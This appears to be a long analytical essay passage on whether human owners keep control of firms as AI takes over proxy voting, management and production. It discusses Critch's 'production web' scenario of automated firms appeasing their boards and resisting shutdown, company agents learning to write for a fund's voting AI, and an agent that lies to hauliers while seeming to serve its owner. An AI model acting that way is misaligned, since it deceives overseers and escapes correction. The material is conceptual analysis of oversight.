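Contested elections for directors are rare. By June 2026, only one had gone to a vote that season at an American company worth $250 million or more. Boards often give way before a vote. Activists, who are investors that campaign for changes at companies, won 45 board seats in the first quarter of 2026, 41 of them through settlements. The right to remove directors therefore has much of its effect as a threat, but the threat works only if somebody can gather enough votes to carry it out.

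Shareholders may soon find it harder to put questions to a vote. Under Rule 14a-8, companies must include qualifying shareholder proposals in the documents they send before shareholder meetings. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish this rule and leave the matter to state law and each company's governing documents. According to the Pulitzer Center, no state requires boards to publish such proposals.

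### Scattered owners and the funds that replaced them

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, gave the classic account of how shareholders lose control. When each shareholder owns a tiny part of a company, none gains enough to justify studying the business or organising the others. The managers nominate the directors and collect proxies, forms that let somebody else vote for absent shareholders, so in effect the managers choose their own supervisors. Berle and Means classed 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as under management control, and those companies held 58% of the group's wealth.

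Maurice Zeitlin objected in *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974) that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of the 200 companies and had presumed it for the rest. Holderness, Kroszner and Sheehan, in *Were the Good Old Days That Good?* (1999), found that officers and directors held 13% of the average listed company's shares in 1935 and 21% in 1995. That figure should have fallen if ownership had been steadily separating from management.

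Funds now hold many of the shares that households once owned. According to Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, households' share of American public equity fell from 80% in 1970 to 27% by 2017, while institutions' share rose from 16% to 60%.

Institutions also vote a much larger share of their stock than individuals do. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse*, which covers shares held through more than 1,000 brokers and banks, reports that individuals voted 28.0% of their shares in the 2025 season and institutions 76.6%. Because institutions held 71% of these shares, individuals cast only about 13% of the votes. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that individuals owned 6 billion more shares in 2026 than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more, so their turnout may have risen slightly.

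The index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street hold the largest blocks of shares. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that together they cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and that their share could reach 40% within two decades. Each manager has far more influence than any of Berle and Means's small shareholders, but it earns fees on other people's money, so most of the benefit of careful voting goes to its customers and to rival funds.

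Political pressure is now breaking up these blocks. In 2026 each of the three split its voting staff into two independent teams, though Crozier and colleagues, who advise companies on winning shareholder votes, say the two teams still often vote alike. In December the SEC told advisers with passive strategies that they may stop voting, abstain, copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote, or pass the choice to their investors (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). If funds casting 25% of the votes stopped voting, a founder's portion of the votes cast would rise from 15% to 20%.

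### How software came to cast the vote

Large fund managers have to vote at thousands of meetings, so they have long bought advice. Two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, study the ballots and recommend how to vote on each item. Some clients follow the recommendations without reviewing them, which critics call robovoting. Their votes then depend on the adviser's policy and on how its analysts apply that policy to each company.

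The proxy advice business is in trouble. President Trump ordered closer scrutiny of proxy advisers in December 2025, and several states have sued them or passed laws against them. Glass Lewis plans to drop its single set of standard recommendations in 2027 and have clients choose among several policies or write their own.

JPMorgan's asset management arm, which looks after more than $7 trillion, has replaced proxy advisers with AI. Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) reported the decision in January, citing an internal memo. A *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* describes the replacement, a platform called Proxy IQ that manages the votes, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. By June, according to Crozier and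 colleagues, Wells Fargo had also stopped relying on outside recommendations and was using its own voting system.

The portfolio managers at JPMorgan can still reject the AI's recommendations. But if 3,000 meetings have ten items each and a manager spends five minutes on each item, checking them all takes 2,500 hours. Even a large team would probably look closely at a few contested votes and accept the AI's recommendations on the rest, as an owner does in Aghion and Tirole's model when she knows less than the agent.

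ExxonMobil lets individual shareholders automate their votes. Under a programme that the SEC's staff allowed in September 2025, a shareholder signs up once, and the company then votes her shares as its board recommends. GableGotwals' *ExxonMobil Breaks New Ground with Retail Voting Program Authorized by SEC* explains that she can apply this instruction to every vote or exclude contested director elections and major deals such as mergers. She can also withdraw at no cost, or override the instruction at a particular meeting by voting herself. The law firm Skadden notes that the SEC asked for views on standing instructions as early as 2010.

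Only one other company, BigBear.ai, offered such a programme by June 2026. That may change, because in September the SEC's staff approved versions for Goldman Sachs and Tesla, and any company may copy Tesla's. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, explains why Goldman might want one. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. Out of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted for the bonuses, 25 were voted against and 25 weren't voted. If those last 25 had all been voted with the board, opposition would have fallen from 33% to 25% without anyone changing their mind.

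Automatic votes could decide a closer question. Suppose the board proposes paying executives in new shares, which needs a majority of the votes cast. Holders of 35 shares vote for the plan, holders of 40 vote against it, and holders of the other 25 cast no vote themselves. The plan passes if the holders of at least six of those 25 shares have signed up for automatic voting.

The shareholder activist James McRitchie called the approved design "blatantly one-sided". He wants investors to be able to give standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on pay. In October the SEC's staff said that companies don't have to accept such instructions, but that a programme may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations under some conditions.

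The same technology could serve owners much better than it does. An AI agent could read every ballot and vote as Ruth would if she spent an evening on each one, which would remove the main reason Berle and Means gave for shareholders' passivity. For this to work, savers would need a right to direct the vote and instructions describing what they want, and most have neither.

### Ruth's vote from start to finish

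Some funds now give savers part of that right. Vanguard (2026) lets investors in many of its index funds pick a policy for how the fund votes their part of its shares. The number who did so rose from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year. They held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion eligible, or less than 4%, and the fund manager still chose the policy for the rest.

If Ruth's fund offers this choice and its manager uses an AI like JPMorgan's, her vote passes through the following steps.

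| Step | Who or what does it | Human judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the investment | Ruth picks the fund; a formula picks the shares | Which fund to buy |
| Choosing a voting policy | Ruth, if she responds to the offer | One choice from a short list |
| Writing the policy | Fund managers and proxy advisers | A good deal, but only in general terms |
| Applying the policy to a ballot | AI | A manager may overrule it |
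| Casting the vote | An electronic system | None |
| Acting on the result | The company's directors | A good deal, especially if the vote is advisory |

Votes are already delivered electronically for over 96% of voted shares, according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings*. This step matters least, because delivering a vote by computer does not change it. Applying a voting policy, however, can require judgment. If the policy favours "long-term value" and the company proposes to spend $400 million on new warehouses, a person or a program has to judge whether the warehouses would create it.

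Suppose AI agents run the storage company too. They write the annual report and draft the board's recommendations. A formula has already picked the fund's shares, and the fund's AI reads the report, applies the voting policy and votes for the directors, who approve the agents' plans. People wrote the policy and people sit on the board, but nobody in this process has to visit a warehouse or ask a grower what she pays.

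The company would easily meet the first condition, since people own it and still have the right to replace the directors. It could fail the second, because the fund's AI would be in the same position as the adviser that read only Ruth's monthly report. American funds have to disclose how they voted, so the company's agents could study which wording had won votes before and learn to write for the fund's AI.

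The vote could still be useful if one shareholder had a reason to investigate. An activist with 5% of the company who discovered that the new warehouses were standing empty could gain a lot by telling the other shareholders, and AI would make the investigation cheaper for her. The funds' software would then only need to judge whether her argument was good. This protects owners against waste fairly well, but it does much less to protect a purpose such as cheap storage, because no activist makes money by discovering that the growers are paying too much.

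### Whether owners want only money

According to the separation argument, this is not a problem. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Owners with other aims can pursue them with the proceeds. Ruth could use her share of a higher profit to pay part of the growers' rent.

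The argument fits automated firms well. Thousands of owners who disagree about much else can agree on profit, which is much easier to state and measure than most other goals. An AI that voted for whatever raised the share price would then be doing what its owners needed.

Hart and Zingales accept this for corporate gifts to charity, because owners can donate the money just as well themselves. They reject it where the profit and the harm come from the same act and owners can't cheaply undo the harm. One of their examples is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines like those used in mass killings. Shareholders who care about the killings could donate their profits to gun control, but that might achieve less than if Walmart didn't sell the magazines.

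In their numerical example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 in a way that causes $60 of pollution damage. If the owners could clean up for $40, they should choose the dirty method, pay for the cleaning and keep $110, as Friedman would advise. If cleaning up costs $80, that plan leaves them only $70. If they leave the pollution, society as a whole gets $90 after subtracting the damage, which is less than the $100 from the clean method.

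Owners may not count harm to strangers in full. If a shareholder gives it a weight λ between 0 and 1, she votes for the clean method when

100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6.

She has to care about other people's losses almost as much as her own. If the pollution did $200 of damage, a λ above 1/4 would be enough. The size of her holding doesn't matter, because Hart and Zingales assume she feels responsible for the harm in proportion to her shares.

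A takeover can impose the dirty method even when shareholders would vote for the clean one. Suppose the clean company is worth $100, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and says he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110 if he gets a majority. A small shareholder knows that her decision almost certainly won't affect the result. If the bid succeeds, she is better off with $120 than $110, and if it fails, she can sell to him at $120 and buy back at $100. Everyone sells, and the bidder switches to the dirty method and gains $30.

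Doing the reverse loses money, because a buyer would pay $150 for the dirty company and own one worth $100 after cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". They add that hostile takeovers are now rare, and that American legal rules and companies' defences make this pressure much harder to apply. Boards and fund managers still contribute to drift because they often believe the law requires them to maximise value.

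Software could build that belief into every vote. An AI that a fund instructs to maximise returns votes like a shareholder with λ = 0, whatever the fund's savers want. It would also accept any high enough bid. Even if most of the savers had a λ of 0.9, the fund would vote for the dirty method, against their wishes and without anyone deciding that it should.

Hart and Zingales propose that boards put broad questions of policy to a shareholder vote. Funds could poll their investors or compete by promising to vote a certain way. Unlike a takeover, a vote can go in either direction. Requiring a proposal to have the backing of, say, 5% of the shares could keep out frivolous questions. Hart and Zingales blame American rules for discouraging such votes in the past. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound refuse to hold a shareholder vote on desegregation.

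They also concede that voting may not combine very different preferences into a sensible policy, in which case maximising value could be the best workable goal. A board allowed to pursue several aims can use one to excuse failure at another. This problem could be worse with AI agents, which can produce a plausible justification for almost any result in seconds.

### What shareholders choose when asked

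So far, little evidence suggests that most shareholders want to give up profit for other ends. No environmental proposal won a majority in the 2025 or 2026 season, according to Randall. Average support for proposals on disclosing political spending reached a record in 2026, but it was only 42%. These votes are a weak test of what shareholders want, because the proposals are usually advisory and are often only requests for a report. A shareholder who votes against another report on emissions may still want lower emissions.

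Broadridge's figures suggest that funds' votes can change independently of individuals' views. Institutions' support for environmental and social proposals fell from 40.4% in 2021 to 14.8% in 2025, while individuals' support fell only from 17.9% to 15.8%. The mix of proposals changed over those years, and some later ones opposed environmental and social causes, but individuals voted on the same mix. Broadridge says legal and political pressure contributed to the institutions' decisions. The votes that funds cast for their customers may therefore have changed substantially without the customers changing their minds.

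Vanguard's programme comes closer to asking savers what they want. The percentages in the table are shares of the money for which investors actively chose a voting policy.

| Policy | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 38% |
| Use the fund's own policy | 36% | 28% |
| Put investors' wealth first | Not offered | 22% |
| Favour environmental and social aims | 45% | 12% |

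The early volunteers probably cared more than most about these questions, so the decline in the last row may largely reflect who joined later. Choices also varied by age, with 38% of investors under 30 choosing the environmental and social policy in 2026, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. With preferences this varied, no single vote by the fund could represent all its customers. But 38% chose to follow the board, whose recommendations in an automated firm would probably start as an AI agent's draft.

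### Founders who keep the votes

Some founders avoid this by keeping most of the votes themselves. In a dual-class company, one kind of share carries more votes than the other. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while the others carry one, she has 100 votes to the other shareholders' 90 and wins every ordinary election. This structure can protect any of her aims from a takeover. Hart and Zingales, who name Google and Facebook as examples, suggest that a founder with social aims might use it that way.

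Votes on leaving Delaware show how much difference concentrated ownership makes. Between January 2025 and May 2026, 33 Delaware companies proposed moving their legal home to Nevada or Texas, whose laws tend to favour management. Crozier and colleagues report that controlling shareholders guaranteed the result at 12 of them, and seven more moves passed at companies where founders or insiders held between 25% and 50%. Moves passed at only six of the 14 companies without such a block.

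Tesla has one class of shares, so Elon Musk can get more votes only by owning more shares. In October 2025 he told investors that he wasn't comfortable building a "robot army" of the humanoid robots Tesla is developing unless he had at least "a strong influence" over it, and that he worried about shareholders removing him. The proxy adviser ISS advised shareholders to reject his new pay package, worth nearly $1 trillion in shares if Tesla met extremely ambitious targets, and he called proxy advisers "corporate terrorists", according to Fox (2026), in *JPMorgan’s Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors*. Shareholders approved the package on 6 November with more than 75% of the votes cast. If paid in full, it would raise his stake from about 15% to around 25%.

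A shareholder with a quarter of the votes doesn't have formal control, but low turnout brings them close to it. Suppose a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, and holders of 60% of the shares Musk doesn't own vote on it. Musk would need about 35% of the other votes cast to win if he held 15% of the shares, but only about 22% if he held 25%.

Standing instructions could lower that further. If holders of another 10% of the shares, who would otherwise not vote, had told Tesla to vote their shares with the board, and the board agreed with Musk, he would need only 11% of the remaining votes. The SEC's staff approved Tesla's programme for such instructions ahead of a delayed annual meeting and a possible vote on merging with SpaceX, which Musk also runs (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*).

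Musk's argument has some force if the aim is to keep control human. A founder with a large block of votes has good reason to find out what the firm's AI is doing, and he can act on what he learns without first persuading a million savers and their funds' software. He would meet the first condition more clearly than any index fund does, and probably the second and third as well. But a firm that does its work with robots has no workforce that could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did, so shareholders would be among the few people inside the company who could stop him. The votes he wants for protection would take most of that power from them but leave them their share of the profit.

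## Whether competition leaves owners any goals to choose

Votes can protect a founder from other shareholders, but not from rival firms. If a firm can survive by only one course, its owner has no choice and fails the fourth condition, even if she holds every share. Ruth could be in this position once every other warehouse in the county uses AI to set prices, sign suppliers and plan expansion.

### The production web

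In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about how such competition might end, with automated firms gradually taking control of the economy away from people, who eventually die out. In the first version, software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it direct their staff. The table below lists the steps that follow. The last two columns sort them by cause, which Critch doesn't do.

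| Step | Is competition enough? | Does it need AI with aims of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms automate management because those that don't fall behind | Yes | No |
| Automated firms trade mostly with one another and form a "production web" | Yes | No |
| Software and robots replace the workers, who get generous retirement packages | Yes, if machines are cheaper | No |
| Firms stop using banks run by people, which are too slow, and auditors lose track | Yes | No |
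| Firms pursue production for its own sake | Not obviously | Yes, as Critch tells it |
| Boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them | Partly, since speed alone can leave a board uninformed | Yes, for the appeasing |
| Nobody can shut the firms down | Partly, since people depend on their goods | Yes, for defending themselves against their owners |
| Firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen | Partly, since each firm may leave the damage to others | Probably, since owners need to breathe too |

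Competition explains the first four steps well, but in those steps people lose only the management of the firms. An obedient firm could trade in the same web just as quickly and still pay its owners a dividend. To explain how owners lose control as well, Critch supposes that the firms' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned for business success. In that case the owners lose control because nobody gave the software their goals.

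Critch mainly argues that the outcome doesn't depend on who takes which step. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of losing their customers. In the fastest version, the firms are DAOs, and one of them buys controlling shares in large real estate companies, so software takes over the owner's right as well. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting one firm's AI would then achieve little, because the other firms would carry on.

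Competition can also weaken an owner's control over an AI that obeys her. Suppose Ruth's expansion agent meets her every Monday to ask about difficult trade-offs. A rival drops such meetings and starts signing leases days earlier, so Ruth tells her agent to stop asking. The agent obeys and from then on settles some questions differently than she would have. Every owner in the county might prefer that they all keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one who does.

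### The missing premise

According to the argument from competition, a firm will fail unless it uses AI for every decision, as its rivals do, so owners must also let AI decide what the firm is for. But Ruth can let her agents set every price and still tell them to keep storage cheap for growers. The conclusion follows only if any goal other than growth is fatal to the firm.

Whether a firm can survive pursuing a goal depends on what the goal costs and how much the firm can spare. Ruth's firm makes £200,000 a year before the growers' discount. If the discount costs £40,000, she still makes £160,000 and can carry on indefinitely. If competition cuts prices until she would make only £30,000 without the discount, she loses £10,000 a year with it. She then has to reduce the discount, pay for it with other money or eventually close.

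In textbook competition, firms make no profit beyond a normal return on the owner's own money, which economists count as a cost. Suppose Ruth has £1.5 million in the firm and no debt, and similar investments elsewhere return 6%. Even in a perfectly competitive market, her firm would bring her £90,000 a year, which she could spend on the growers. A competitor who had borrowed £1.5 million at 6% would owe that £90,000 to a lender. An owner without debt therefore has some choice of goals even where competition is fierce.

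### What slower growth costs

A goal may also slow a firm's growth without causing a loss. Suppose a scrupulous firm grows 8% a year and its rival 10%, from the same starting size. After 30 years the scrupulous firm is about ten times its original size and the rival about 17 times. The first is then

(1.08 ÷ 1.10)³⁰ ≈ 58%

of the size of the second. If AI raised the two growth rates to 80% and 100%, the figure would be

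(1.80 ÷ 2.00)³⁰ ≈ 4%.

In both cases the scrupulous firm's growth rate is a fifth lower than its rival's, but its size relative to the rival falls by about 2% a year in the first case and 10% in the second. It would take about 250 years to shrink to 1% of the rival's size in the first case and 44 years in the second. The same scruple therefore reduces a firm's relative size much faster in a fast-growing economy.

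A firm can survive with a small share. After 30 years of 80% annual growth, the scrupulous firm would be more than 45 million times its original size. In practice, it would run out of land and customers first, and its rival would run out even sooner. The gap may also narrow. If the growers' discount stays at £40,000 while the firm's profit rises from £200,000 to £2 million, the discount falls from 20% of profit to 2%.

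A small firm may still fail if larger rivals can take something it needs. They might outbid it for electricity or computing, or improve their AI so quickly that only a very large firm could afford to keep up. Rising rents would ruin a tenant, though not Ruth, who owns her building. A larger rival could also buy the firm and drop its goal. Hart and Zingales showed how dispersed shareholders may sell to such a bidder against their wishes, but a sole owner can refuse.

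### Whether markets select for profit

The premise that only profit-seeking firms survive has a long history in economics. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms with positive profits survive and those with losses disappear. By that standard, Ruth can give up £40,000 and still survive. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection makes it reasonable to assume that firms maximise returns.

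Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested Friedman's version in a mathematical model and reached the opposite conclusion. They define profit as the money owners eventually receive, with later payments counting for less. Each firm has a stock of capital that rises and falls with its uncertain earnings, and the firm fails if the stock runs out. As the stock grows, an extra pound in the firm adds less and less, until the owner would rather have the pound herself. An owner who maximises her payouts therefore sets a ceiling and withdraws everything above it. Since the stock can never exceed the ceiling, a run of losses long enough to exhaust it is certain to happen eventually.

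In a simplified version, a firm starts with £300,000 in cash. Each year it has a 60% chance of gaining £100,000 and a 40% chance of losing £100,000.

- If the owner withdraws everything above £300,000, the firm is certain to fail, on average after about 21 years.
- If she withdraws nothing, it has a 70% chance of never failing.

She could also withdraw less each year than the firm earned on average, and the firm would still have some chance of lasting for ever. Even a firm that is certain to fail eventually can last a long time. If the firm started with £1 million and she withdrew only what was above that, it would last about 800 years on average.

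In Dutta and Radner's model, investors will fund any firm that pays the going rate of return, even if it doesn't maximise payouts. If the best warehouse could return 12% and investors require 8%, its manager can use the difference to build up a reserve or for some other purpose. As new firms keep entering and the payout-maximisers among them keep failing, firms that don't maximise payouts eventually make up almost all the survivors.

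This partly helps Ruth, because it means a firm can pursue other goals and survive. But the firms that survive in the model hold money back from their owners. Her expansion agent, which reinvested every penny for ten years, behaved somewhat like them. Competition could therefore fill an economy with firms that accumulate wealth and pay out little, which gives Critch's fifth step a possible cause other than disobedient AI. The agent would gain this survival advantage only if it kept a reserve. If it put all the cash into a deposit on the plot next door, one bad year could put the firm out of business.

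Dutta and Radner allow one exception. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, no investor would accept less than the best return, so only firms that maximise payouts would get funding. This exception matters more for automated firms because software makes copying faster. A competitor could license Ruth's pricing agent within a week, though it couldn't copy her site or her customers' trust as easily. In the model, even a short delay in copying leaves some room for other goals.

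Other theorists disagree about what markets select. Blume and Easley's *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (2002) finds that selection does favour profit-maximising firms, but that even so, markets don't behave in the long run as standard theory predicts. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as profit. Dutta and Radner point out that economists who count all earnings as profit, including what the firm keeps, will find that selection favours profit-maximisers.

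Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can improve its chances of survival relative to its rivals by giving up some profit to make them lose more. For example, if two warehouses each make £200,000, one could cut its prices until it makes £180,000 and the other makes £120,000. An agent whose goal was to outlast the competition might do this even if its owner didn't want a price war.

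### Owners with other aims that have lasted

Industrial foundations control many Danish companies, including Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. An industrial foundation is an independent non-profit that owns a business, usually because the founder irrevocably gave it the shares. Its charter normally makes preserving the company its main aim, and the foundation may also give money to charity.

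Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish firms owned by foundations with about 50,000 others. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned firms survive past age 40, against 10% of the others. This comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership, because founders often transfer a company when it is about 30 years old, and companies that fail earlier never become foundation-owned. But among firms that survived to 30, 70% of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, against 20% of the others.

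The foundation-owned firms also financed 52% of their assets with owners' money, compared with 42% for the others. This fits both Dutta and Radner's account of survival and Ruth's advantage over a competitor in debt. It doesn't prove that foundations cause firms to last, because founders may choose them for companies that were already stable. The foundation-owned firms were also much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38. Thomsen and colleagues found longer survival among large firms too. Compared with family firms, however, the difference in yearly closures and mergers was not statistically significant after they adjusted for size and performance.

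Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, find no sign that the survival of foundation-owned firms comes with poor results. They matched listed foundation-owned firms around the world with others of similar size in the same industry, and the foundation-owned firms did at least as well on profitability and market value. Firms owned by charitable foundations did no worse than those whose foundations served a family. Several Danish foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for the research.

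These foundations show that a firm can compete without an owner who wants the profit for herself, but they are weaker evidence that it can afford a costly purpose in its own operations. A charitable foundation can let its company earn as much as possible and give away the dividends, which costs the company no more than paying dividends to any other owner. Ruth's discount, by contrast, directly lowers the firm's income. If an owner mainly wants to preserve the company, competition is less likely to prevent that than any other goal.

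The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that such an owner can still act. Through its investment company, it held just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). It wanted to replace much of the company's board, while the board wanted more continuity. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the board and the Foundation had failed to agree, and that the chair and six other directors would leave because the Foundation held most of the votes. On 14 November, shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the new board (resolutions published by Novo Nordisk, 2025).

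Within 24 days, the owner had used its right to change who supervised the company. But the Foundation said it wanted the company to regain its "growth momentum", which competition was already pushing it to do. It also supported the chief executive, unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, so the dispute didn't test whether staff would follow a dismissed manager.

Even foundations disagree about how closely to supervise their companies. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, told investors that the Foundation doesn't want to be so involved in the long term, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. Majken Schultz, chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, said she would never do what Sørensen did, Kongskov (2026) reports in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*. She wants Carlsberg to know in advance where the foundation's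 "red lines" are.

Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, give some support to her approach. They found that foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation's board stays at a distance from management, perhaps because its members then judge the company as outside owners would. An owner may therefore lose nothing by leaving operations alone, provided she still receives reliable information. Schultz's red lines would also suit an AI agent, which could check each decision against them without waiting for a meeting.

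### Whether obedience costs anything

The main reply to Critch is that an obedient AI need not cost more than a disobedient one. Two copies of the same model can run two warehouses equally well, one for an owner who wants growth and the other for an owner who wants a steady income. An agent with its own aims may even cost more, for example if it spends a tenth of its owner's computing budget on work nobody asked for. Owners would then buy the agents that follow instructions, and competition between suppliers would improve them.

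This seems right wherever owners can see that an agent has disobeyed. But Ruth sees only the savings, so she may renew the licence of an agent that lies to hauliers. Competition then also rewards some agents that only appear to serve their owners.

Obedient AI also doesn't solve problems between firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps the wages it saves, but the sales lost when its former workers spend less are spread across all the firms. They therefore automate more than is good for them collectively, and their profits can fall. The problem is worst in industries with many small competitors, such as Ruth's. The model covers a single industry of identical firms over one period, and layoffs haven't yet been as large or as fast as it requires. But it shows how owners who want only money could all end up with less, even if their AI does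 exactly what they ask.

### The cost of oversight

Even if a goal costs nothing, an owner needs time to check that her agents are pursuing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how AI companies are handing research over to AI agents, cites Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, a ten-hour job would consist of two hours of work and eight of waiting. Halving the wait would cut the job to six hours, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the rest of the wait would cut it to two hours, tripling its speed. The paper points out that each further step away from human involvement brings a larger gain than the last, so the temptation to continue grows.

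The 80% figure overstates how much work is lost to oversight, though. Some sessions may be waiting for a new task instead of a check, and a person can start other sessions while one waits. If Ruth runs five agents and each waits 80% of the time, together they do as much work as one agent that never waits. Each job still takes longer, which matters a great deal when setting an hourly price but very little when planning a new warehouse.

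As work gets cheaper, checking it also becomes a larger share of the total cost. Suppose a job costs £100 to do and £10 to check, so a firm that skips the check saves 9%. If AI cuts the cost of the job to £1 and the check still costs £10, skipping it saves 91%. This shift is central to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which argues that human verification becomes the scarce resource in an AI economy. The paper predicts that more of the income will go to those who can verify work and take responsibility for it. If so, some customers will pay for checked work, and a firm that does the checks could have an advantage over one that skips them, at least where mistakes are expensive.

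The time an owner needs depends on which decisions she insists on making. Ruth would spend 730 hours a year approving every hourly price for a single pallet space at five minutes each, but 24 hours a year reviewing the firm's purpose for two hours a month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest method and turns into rubber-stamping under pressure. Setting objectives and reviewing overall results works at any scale, but it reveals harm to individuals late. Ruth could combine the two by reviewing results monthly and personally approving only decisions that exceed a certain value or affect the growers.

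Competition is therefore much more likely to force owners out of daily decisions than out of choosing goals. It most threatens that choice in industries where a small early lead could become permanent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that these companies expect this of their own industry, and it describes them handing over functions that include setting the direction of research. In such an industry, even the few hours a month owners need to choose goals could seem too long a delay.

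A rule that slowed every firm equally would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, but in one version of his story, countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and prosper, until the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Ruth's county could require every warehouse owner to meet her agents on Mondays, but a warehouse just across the border could still sign leases without a meeting.

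## Whether owners keep their wealth and legal title when human labour loses its value

Suppose Ruth's firm survives its competitors, and she still owns the building, the land under it and every share. Over the following decades, AI takes over most paid work. Ruth, like everyone else, then lives on what she owns or on what others give her. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks owners could live well in such an economy but would not stay in charge of it. His main evidence is the fate of Europe's landed aristocracy.

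Before industrialisation, aristocrats owned most of their countries' capital, which was mainly land, and dominated their governments. Industry needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, which should have benefited people who already had capital. Yet within 100 to 200 years aristocrats had become minor figures in most industrial countries, often without a revolution. Millidge gives five reasons for this decline and expects all of them to apply to human owners in an AI economy.

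### Why landowners lost their lead

Industrialisation changed which property was most valuable. The economist John Kay notes that agricultural estates were the main form of capital two centuries ago, while farming now accounts for a much smaller part of output. Factories earned more than farms and could expand much faster, so people who started with little became richer than the landowners. Computing power and AI systems might overtake today's property in the same way. Ruth's warehouse could keep its value and still become insignificant beside the new wealth, as many good farms did.

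An owner could avoid this by holding a little of everything, but new industries are hard to buy into. An index fund mostly holds established companies, while much of the growth happens in firms that haven't yet sold shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic became very large while private, and Ruth's fund couldn't simply buy their shares. Some founders need so little outside money that they never offer investors much of the business.

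Owners also have to share the gains with whoever uses their property. Suppose a field brings in £100 a year from a farmer, and an industrialist who built a factory on it would earn £1,000 before rent. A landlord who knew this and had no competitors could charge almost the whole £1,000. But the landlord knows little about manufacturing, and the industrialist could rent the field next door instead, so the landlord settles for £150 and the industrialist keeps £850. Tenant farmers had rarely kept so much, since every landlord knew what a field would yield. Millidge expects AI agents to build up capital of their own from gains that human owners don't know enough to charge for.

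As the model of real authority predicts, investors already have less influence over a company than its managers, who know more about it. Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI agents run companies in industries that investors barely understand. People could then lose control in practice long before they lose legal title to their assets.

### How fast a share can shrink

Millidge's remaining reason is dilution. In a growing economy, the original owners keep their share of the total only if none of the gains go to newcomers. If they lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, it halves in about 69 rounds. If they lose 50% each time, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happens now, they have about 3% of their original share left after five rounds.

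A round has no fixed length, but suppose it is the time the economy takes to double. At 3% growth, that is about 23 years. Owners who lose half their share each round would be down to 3% of their original share after about 117 years, which is roughly how long Millidge thinks the aristocracy's decline took. Owners who lose 1% each round would take 1,600 years to lose half their original share. If AI made the economy double every year, these periods would shrink to five years and 69 years.

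This calculation assumes that newcomers take part of all wealth, including the old wealth. If they instead take half of only the new wealth, and the economy doubles each round, the original owners' share falls by a quarter each round. After five rounds they still hold 24% and are 7.6 times as rich as at the start. Even under the first, harsher assumption they are no poorer, because about 3% of an economy that has grown 32-fold is as much as the whole of the original one. Millidge himself expects most people to live better than they do now while their share shrinks. Ruth could still suffer if the price of something she needed, such as energy, rose faster than her wealth.

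Some people expect the opposite, that shares of wealth will freeze. On this view, if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, and nobody can catch up by working or founding a business. Scott Alexander raises several doubts about this forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Voters may be less tolerant of great fortunes once the economy no longer needs capitalism to grow. Large families also divide fortunes. If an owner has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth.

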